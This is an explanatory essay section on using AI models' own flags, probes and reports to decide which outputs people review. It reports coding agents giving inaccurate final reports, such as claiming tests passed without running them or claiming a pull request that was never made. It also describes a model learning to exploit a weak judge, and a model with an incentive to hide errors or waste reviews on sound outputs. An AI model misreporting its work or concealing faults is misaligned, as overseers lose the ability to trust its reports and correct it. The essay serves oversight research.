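The figures are weak evidence about how often a frontier model notices its mistakes, because the models tested had only 7 to 15 billion parameters, far fewer than the best current ones, and lacked the long training in checking their own reasoning that recent models get. But the study does separate failing to notice an error from being unable to fix it, which look alike from outside. These models could often repair an error once something made them doubt it, but they rarely doubted it on their own. That favours combining the fourth view with the fifth, so that another reader questions the output and the model that wrote it tries to resolve the doubt before a person gets involved.

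### Recognising high stakes

Even a model that ranked its errors perfectly would need to identify which ones could do serious harm. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) tested whether a model's internal activity shows when a conversation has high stakes. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Because the model computes them anyway, running a probe takes about a millionth of the compute needed to run a separate language model.

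They built theirs in three steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote a varied set of high-stakes and low-stakes messages, such as a complaint about danger on a building site and an argument about where to have dinner.
2. The researchers ran the messages through Llama-3.3-70B and trained the probe to tell the two kinds apart from activity in one of the model's 80 layers.
3. They tested the probe on six other datasets, including medical records, mental-health posts and requests to use software tools.

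The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model tested caught 55%.

These results probably overstate how well both methods would work in practice. GPT-4o labelled which test cases were high-stakes, and the researchers removed the ones it rated as ambiguous. People who checked its labels mostly agreed with them, but a real queue includes the ambiguous cases. Surface wording could also cause the probe to make errors. It classed a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency", and jokes could make a serious request look harmless to it.

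A probe with these rates would flag 43% of the 20 critical outputs in the example and 1% of the other 980, for 8.6 correct flags and 9.8 false ones. If reviewers read all the flagged outputs and chose their remaining reviews at random, they would prevent about 37.5 units of harm, slightly more than with the better risk score. This assumes that the stakes of every critical output are visible in its text. If they are visible in only half, the figure falls to about 21.

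The probe detects stakes that are evident in the text, as when someone asks about a drug dose. Nothing in the date function's text indicated its stakes.

### What no amount of training can add

Suppose agents at two companies write the same date function after reading the same files and instructions. Seven months later, a billing developer at one company adopts the function, while nobody at the other company does. The agents' contexts were identical when they finished the work, so no training could have taught a model to flag the function at the first company but not at the second.

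Training can teach a model how often a given type of output becomes important later. If 2% of helper functions of a certain kind end up being used in billing, a well-trained model could estimate a 2% chance for each one. Similar functions would all get the same estimate, so reviewers would still not know which one to read. People often can't predict later reuse either, so this limit applies to anyone who judges an output when it is first produced.

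Giving the model more information about its surroundings could still help:

| Added to the context | What the model could learn about the date function |
|---|---|
| A list of what currently uses it | Only the calendar page at first, then billing seven months later |
| A list of gates and what lies behind them | An error that reaches billing could affect every customer |
| Who else can use the code | Other teams can adopt the function without asking |
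| Projects planned for the coming year | New billing dates are on the way, if anyone has planned them yet |

The list of current dependents is the easiest to supply for software. It is most useful when an agent changes existing code, since a new function has no dependents yet. An agent about to edit the date function in its eighth month could see that billing now relies on it and ask for a review.

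A team could therefore ask the model again whenever the list changes. It might tell the model that an untested function written for a calendar will now set customers' charge dates, and ask what could go wrong. In the example, 60 outputs a week begin to feed a gate. Asking again about all 60 would cost about $7 a week at 12 cents each, which is what the most expensive AI code reviews in Shen and colleagues' test cost on average. This amounts to the third view, with the model helping to decide which of the outputs behind a gate people read first.

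Models can probably use facts about how their outputs are used and how accurate they are, when they have them. When Yin and colleagues gave the 18 models their true accuracy in each subject, all of them repeated the figures correctly. Repeating a number is much easier than working out what it means for billing, but the result suggests that a team should supply these facts where it can, instead of asking the model to guess them.

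### What agents report about their work

A model could suspect an error, understand the stakes and still leave both out of its report. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared coding agents' final messages with automatic logs of the agents' actions. Their data came from 5,851 sessions with real developers, most of whom used Claude Code.

On average, the final message mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical message made four claims, so most of the omissions are ordinary summarising. A reviewer needs to know whether the omitted actions include the doubtful ones.

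Some of the examples are worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported creating a pull request, but the log contained no such step. These reports may have been mistakes, so they don't show that the agents meant to mislead.

When an agent followed its original plan, its report matched the log fairly closely. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. This is awkward for reviewers, because a change of plan often means that the agent met something unexpected.

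In a rough comparison, reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions in sessions where developers later changed or removed its code than in other sessions. How far the agent had departed from its plan did not predict these changes. Since nearly all reports leave out many actions, an incomplete report is a poor warning sign of later trouble.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to match some of the claims to the logs, and checked its results by hand on 99 difficult claims. The model found support for 67% of them, while the human check found support for only 36%. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims. The check also shows that a language model can greatly overestimate how much of an agent's account the log supports, even when it has the log.

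### Training models to admit faults

OpenAI has trained a model to write a separate report on its own shortcomings. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which it tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers the user as usual, and training rewards the answer for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness.
2. A further instruction asks for a confession. The model has to list every instruction the answer should have met, including unstated ones, judge whether it met each of them, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
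3. A second reward depends only on how honest and complete the confession is. Admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, but some counts were wrong. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure includes cases where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of faults that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model misbehaved in half the cases, it hid or missed about 9% of its faults.

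OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI attributes this to an honest account being easier to produce than a coherent false one. The company describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) uses simpler training to get models to reveal hidden objectives. It trains a model on conversations in which an assistant answers a factual question incorrectly and then, when the user asks whether it told the truth, admits that it did not.

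Both methods work on faults that the model can recognise. Almost all the misses in OpenAI's tests occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised that it had made a mistake. Making a model more candid would therefore do little to catch an oversight like the date bug. The confession format might still help indirectly, because an agent that had to write down "the result must fall in the following month" as an unstated requirement might then have checked whether the result always did.

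### A model with a reason to conceal

A flag is informative when a model raises it more often for bad outputs than for good ones. A model that gains from having a bad output accepted has an incentive to do the opposite. Even without any malicious aim, a model can learn not to report the problems a reviewer would want to know about if its training rewards finished tasks and penalises interruptions.

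When such a model doesn't flag an output, that is no evidence that the output is safe. Its flags can also do harm by using up limited reviews. If it flagged 50 sound outputs in a week and people read only those, they would prevent no harm, whereas reading the same number chosen at random would prevent 6 units of harm. The reviewers would find nothing wrong, so the team might even conclude that the model was overcautious.

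More accurate self-knowledge makes this worse, because a model that can rank its errors well can also select which ones to leave out. A team can still act on an admission it can confirm, but it shouldn't exempt an output from review because the model reported no problem. Random checks and the gate limit the damage because they don't depend on what the model reports. OpenAI's separate reward for confessions is meant to remove the incentive to hide errors, but it works only to the extent that the rest of training doesn't create another incentive to hide something.

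### Comparing flags with later incidents

None of these studies follows a model's flags through to the harm its outputs eventually caused. A team that logs risk scores for new outputs and checks them against later events could log the model's flags in the same way:

1. When an output appears, ask the model for the chance that it is wrong, the harm an error would do, and anything it did not check. Save the answers with the log of its actions.
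2. Whenever something new comes to depend on the output, ask again with the list of dependents and save those answers separately.
3. After a year, list the incidents the outputs caused and the errors that reviewers corrected in outputs that later proved critical.
4. Calculate AUROC for each set of answers, and for a crude alternative such as the size of the change. Theron's result with step counts shows why the comparison is needed.

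In the example, about 52 critical outputs a year contain an error. That is enough to measure AUROC to within about 0.08, which would distinguish an AUROC of 0.65 from chance.

The records would also help show which ability the model lacked. If it gave a low chance of error for an output that caused an incident, it had failed to detect the mistake. If it flagged a possible mistake but predicted little harm, it had misjudged the stakes, and the second set of answers would show whether a list of dependents corrected that. If the log contains a failed test that the model left out of its report, the reporting was at fault, and more information about the billing system would not have helped.
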